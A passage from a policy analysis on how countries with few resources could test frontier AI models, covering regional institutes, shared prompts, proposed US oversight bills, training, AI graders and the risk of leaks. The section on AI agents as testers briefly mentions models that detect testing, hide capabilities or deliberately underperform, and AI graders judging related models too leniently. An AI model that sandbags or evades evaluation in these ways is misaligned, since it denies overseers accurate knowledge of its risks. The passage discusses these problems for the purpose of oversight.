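Neighbouring countries could set up one institute together. Dias considers regional cooperation particularly promising because neighbours often share social and cultural values, and suggests that developing countries pool data and computing power for testing. Southeast Asia already has some of what such an institute would need. The members of ASEAN, the region's association of states, have agreed on a guide to AI governance that includes a risk assessment template, and a Singaporean programme has built a benchmark, SEA-HELM, that covers several of the region's languages.

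Suppose eight neighbouring countries can each spend $1.5 million a year. At the staffing costs that IFP assumed for the American centre, each could afford about three people, or about 26 in total, whether or not they pool their money. Lower local salaries would raise both numbers. Three people can't cover cybersecurity, biology and several languages, but 26 working in a joint institute might, and the institute would have to test each model only once instead of eight times.

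A region also has more bargaining power. A developer can easily ignore a request from a country with five million customers, but would be more reluctant to refuse a bloc with 200 million. Dias expects tariff threats to deter individual developing countries from regulating foreign AI companies, but those threats would be harder to carry out against eight governments at once.

A shared institute might hire the only experts its members have, leaving no one in their ministries to judge whether its verdicts suit local conditions. It would also be fragile if members could stop paying whenever budgets were tight. Regional bodies for nuclear safeguards avoided some of these problems because their members already had trained nuclear specialists, whereas most countries without an AI institute lack trained specialists in AI.

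### Dividing the work by risk or language

Existing institutes could specialise instead of each trying to test everything. *AI Safety Institutes* suggested dividing the work by region or subject. The international network divided work this way on a small scale in its 2025 exercise on AI agents.

Test questions are easier to share across borders than unreleased models. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that Dias describes, brought together native Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and members of affected communities, to write prompts about hate speech and sex-related crimes. They wrote more than 1,000, and people reviewed and translated all of them. A British tester with access to an unreleased model could not have written those prompts, but could run them in an afternoon and send the answers back to India for marking. India could then test a model that no Indian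 institute had access to. The prompt writers should keep some of the prompts private, because developers can train their models on published ones.

Institutes could save a lot by dividing the work. If ten institutes each ran a full campaign, they would together spend $6.5 million per model. If two of them covered each risk instead, the total would be $1.3 million plus the cost of coordination. Paying for two testers per risk is worthwhile because one can miss a danger or lose access to the model.

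Some dangers would take more than one specialist's expertise to assess. If a user asks in Kiswahili for help with a biological weapon, a biologist in London may not be able to read the exchange, and an evaluator in Nairobi may not recognise a dangerous answer. Institutes would have to schedule joint tests for such cases. Specialising also requires a country to depend on others to assess its most serious risks, which governments may resist when the findings bear on national security.

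### An international body that tests models itself

An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA would employ its own testers, receive models before release and send its findings to every member. Many developing countries would want it to be part of the United Nations, which Dias describes as the forum they consider most legitimate. A 2024 UN survey found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven belonged to all of them.

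The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but neither tests models. According to CEPA, the panel has released its own principles and standards. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has supported a US standards body. Either body might make tests more consistent, but it would leave other governments dependent on the United States.

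Money is not the main obstacle. At IFP's rates, an agency with 150 staff would cost about $68 million a year. Split equally among the UN's 193 members, that is about $350,000 each, which is what IFP assumed one American employee would cost per year before overheads. Poorer countries would presumably pay less.

Access is much harder to arrange. In June 2026, an order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. A similar order would shut out most of an international agency's inspectors, even if they worked inside an American data centre, unless a treaty exempted them. China would have to make the same concession for its developers' models. Without both countries' participation, an agency could still test open-weight models, share methods and publish findings, but it would be unable to test many of the most capable systems before their release.

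Britain's plan is less ambitious. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check that developers manage those risks. It would also aim to keep AI beneficial and out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

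The announcement does not specify who the independent experts would be or what access they would have. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the United States and China to join. Britain's own example is also incomplete because AISI relies on developers' goodwill. That will probably continue during the negotiations, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international agreement before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard could still be useful even without an agency, because a small state could ask a developer for the same evidence that everyone else receives.

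### Putting evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see models that are months from release and internal records that outsiders never receive. METR's team at Anthropic already works this way by agreement. Several American proposals would legally require some form of outside examination, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and lets states adopt stricter rules (Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the discussion draft that followed with two other bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies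 to test models before any deployment, even internal. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

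| Proposal | Who would examine the models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | If it seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | If it was dangerous, though there would be no binding federal safety standards |
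| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further than the company's draft in some respects. He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. For testers who now get a few days with a model, that wait could be as valuable as a larger budget.

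Critics doubt that AI companies should design their own oversight. After Amodei first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it wanted to slow. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argues that the company's draft bill might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits.

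A ban on paying evaluators for a particular result would not remove the conflict of interest, because a developer that can choose its evaluator can hire a more lenient one the next year without giving a reason. A regulator could prevent this by collecting the fees itself and assigning the evaluators.

Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for money, but the government would have to hire enough of them. Placing six in each of five companies would cost about $13.6 million a year at IFP's rates, nearly the American centre's whole budget for 2026. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also come to think like them. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though developers would worry that they might take secrets to competitors.

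Hashim and colleagues see delay as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. A developer that released a new model every four months would release four more before the evaluators started work. The White House can act sooner. Its AI task force, the "SI Force", has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

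All this would mainly expand American capacity. Other countries would benefit when an evaluator found a flaw and the company fixed it, but their governments might not learn what the evaluator saw. Congress could change that by letting evaluators from allied institutes join the teams, or by requiring the regulator to share its verdicts.

### Training people and sharing tools

Countries can start training evaluators without a treaty or a developer's permission. Dias wants richer governments to send experts to train local evaluators, to share their testing tools and to pay for cloud computing. Some testing tools are already free. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot automate the running and scoring of tests, and Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to hold test conversations with another.

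The computers needed to run these tools cost money. According to Dias, a standard evaluation of a medium-sized or large model typically needs at least four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the largest models may need dozens. The UN plans a Global Fund for AI that would help every country reach a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models. Dias argues that the fund will work best if testing is a core part of it. Otherwise, governments will probably spend the money on adopting AI, which is more popular than testing.

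AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that trains officials, ran a two-day course for directorate-level officials in Indonesia and a four-day course for senior managers who carry out AI policy. In four days, officials can learn what to ask of a tester, but not how to elicit a hidden capability from a model that detects when someone is testing it.

Staff would learn more from longer placements at an experienced institute. If a country sends ten people abroad for six months at $4,000 a week each, it spends about $1 million. If a quarter of them leave for better-paid jobs each year, about four remain after three years, and the country has spent about $250,000 for each of them. It should budget for higher salaries as well as for training.

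Burnham has offered to open AISI's expertise to other countries, which could include placements there. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the government has not published how much of this is for testing. Visitors to AISI could learn its methods, but they could not count on seeing unreleased models, because AISI depends on American companies for access to them.

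### Can AI agents do the testing?

AI already does much of the work in AI research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. This compares spending, so it doesn't show that the agents did twice as much useful work. But Anthropic privately estimated that AI had made its research almost twice as fast, which also suggests that AI contributes substantially. Evaluations involve many of the same tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and reading long records.

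AI graders could save a small institute a lot of time. Suppose its testers send a model 10,000 harmful requests in a local language, and the model gives harmful help in 200 cases. If an AI grader catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 3 percent of the harmless answers, it flags 474 answers, of which 180 are harmful. At three minutes each, a person could check the flagged answers in about 24 hours, whereas reading all 10,000 would take 500 hours.

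The grader would miss the other 20 harmful answers. If the person also read 500 of the answers the grader had passed, they would find about one harmful answer, too few to estimate how many remain. The error rates would probably be higher in less widely used languages, because the international network's multilingual exercise found that the AI judge's reliability varied by language. Dias also concludes that people still need to check such judgements for accuracy and local context.

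Automation would remove only part of the cost of the earlier $650,000 campaign. If agents halved the staff's work and took over two-thirds of the expert red-teaming, using $60,000 of computing power, the total would fall to $490,000, a saving of about a quarter. The saving is limited because running the model under test would still cost $200,000 in tokens, and the human uplift study would still need human participants.

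The agents would help more with the shortage of skilled people. The institute's ten staff could finish in three weeks instead of six. But experienced institutes would also gain, and could afford to run far more agents, so a poor country's reviews might improve a lot without catching up with Britain's.

A tester that uses AI agents also comes to depend on the companies it tests. The most capable agents run on the developers' models, so a developer could raise the price or withdraw its service, and a government could order it to do so. If the agent runs on the developer's computers, the developer may also be able to see the test questions. The agent's judgement may be unsound too. According to Faisal, AISI's leaders told Burnham in November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that an AI model always acts as its developers intend. That includes models used as testers. A model might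 score a closely related model too generously or make the same mistakes, because the two learned from similar data.

An institute can reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. Nobody can withdraw a model the institute has already downloaded, and the test questions stay on its own systems. The institute can also have models from two developers grade the same answers, and plant flaws to measure how often each grader misses them. The open model will probably be some months behind the model under test. This gap matters little when the open model only has to confirm a break-in from the records, but more when it has to devise the attack itself or work out whether a stronger model is deliberately underperforming.

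AI agents can take over much of the routine testing, but skilled people still have to decide what to test and whether to trust a test that finds no problems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Using agents to apply those methods faster and more often won't remove the limitations.

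### A state with ten specialists

A hypothetical country of 20 million people has two main languages, neither of them English. Its government uses AI in clinics, schools, the tax office and the benefits office. Its new institute has ten specialists who each work 200 days a year, or 2,000 days in all. A full campaign like the one budgeted earlier takes 300 staff days. At that rate, testing eight leading models would take 2,400 staff days and a large team of outside experts.

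The institute could use its time like this instead:

| Work | What it does | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and accuracy of eight models in the two local languages | Tests them itself | 400 |
| Fifteen AI systems used in public services | Tests them itself | 750 |
| Foreign reports on the general safeguards of eight models | Verifies them | 200 |
| Cyber skills of three open-weight models | Verifies them by repeating part of the tests | 180 |
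| Foreign findings on biological weapons, advanced cyberattacks and deception in eight models | Accepts them after reading | 40 |
| Incidents and advice to ministries | Does the work itself | 230 |
| Training and placements abroad | | 200 |
| Total | | 2,000 |

Public services get the most review time because nobody abroad will test them. Dias points out that testing a model alone misses risks from further training, instructions, filters and anything else a company or ministry builds around it. Dias advises countries with few resources to concentrate on critical uses, such as health care and energy, and on whether organisations manage AI properly, which is easier to check than the technology. An error rate that is acceptable for a shop's chatbot might be far too high for a clinic's, so somebody has to set the standard for each use.

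Suppose the benefits office wants to use a closed American model for a chatbot that explains disability payments. According to a British report, the model complies with 2 percent of harmful requests. The institute obtains 200 of the same requests and sends them to the version the office would buy. It expects the model to comply with about four, and the model complies with five, so the report seems to apply. Twenty would have suggested that the version or its settings differed from those the report covered.

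The specialists then collect 500 real questions from claimants in the main local language. Caseworkers check the chatbot's answers and find 60 wrong, many because they didn't account for a rule that changed last year. The office gives the chatbot the current rules, and a second test produces 15 errors. The institute approves the system on condition that a caseworker confirms every answer telling someone they don't qualify. The contract requires the developer to give a month's notice before changing the model, so the institute has time to ask the 500 questions again.

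None of this requires access to the model's weights or an expert in biological weapons. The institute accepts foreign findings on such weapons because it couldn't check them well, and because they hardly affect this purchase. A model that can help a terrorist endangers the country whether or not the benefits office buys it. The foreign findings are more useful for deciding how to protect hospitals, laboratories and power stations.

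The plan would fail if foreign institutes stopped sharing their reports or lost access to new models. The government should decide in advance what to do if that happens. It could keep using the previous version for a while, move to an open-weight model that the institute can test, or let the new version handle only low-risk work. It could also make itself useful to its partners by offering them its tests in the two local languages, which larger institutes would struggle to write.

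### Does sharing make theft and misuse more likely?

The strongest objection to sharing is that each additional institute holding jailbreaks, unprotected models or questions about biological weapons gives thieves another target and adds people who might leak the material. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of at least one loss rose from about 6 percent with three organisations to about 55 percent with forty.

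One option is to share an assessment's conclusions without its dangerous details. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, can imagine safety warnings going even to China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, according to CEPA. Such a warning can identify the model, the kind of danger and the urgency without describing any laboratory steps. *AI Safety Institutes* recommends that institutes share sensitive findings only through secure channels, and that countries assure one another that they will keep the information confidential.

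Sharing only reports with most institutes would reduce the risk considerably. Suppose three institutes keep the dangerous material, each with a 2 percent chance of losing it in a year, and 37 others receive only reports, each with a 0.2 percent chance of leaking something dangerous from them. The chance of at least one loss or leak is then about 13 percent, compared with 55 percent if all 40 held the material and 6 percent if the three shared nothing. A leaked report would probably do less harm than a stolen model.

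Governments that receive only a review's conclusions have to trust the reviewers. They could rely less on that trust by sending testers to work on the host institute's computers and bring home their conclusions but no files. The testers would still remember some of what they saw, so hosts would have to vet them. The graded scale could also cover security, so that an institute would receive dangerous material only after assessors had checked that it could protect the material.

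Secrecy also protects less as open-weight models improve. The best of them are close behind closed models on cyber tasks, so keeping a foreign institute away from a closed model may only deny it a few months' warning of what criminals will soon be able to do with software anyone can download. This is a good reason to share early warnings and defensive advice, but little reason to share a weapons recipe or a closed model's weights, since a few months can matter a great deal and a stolen model cannot be recovered. Tests for caste bias or errors about disability payments need hardly any secrecy.
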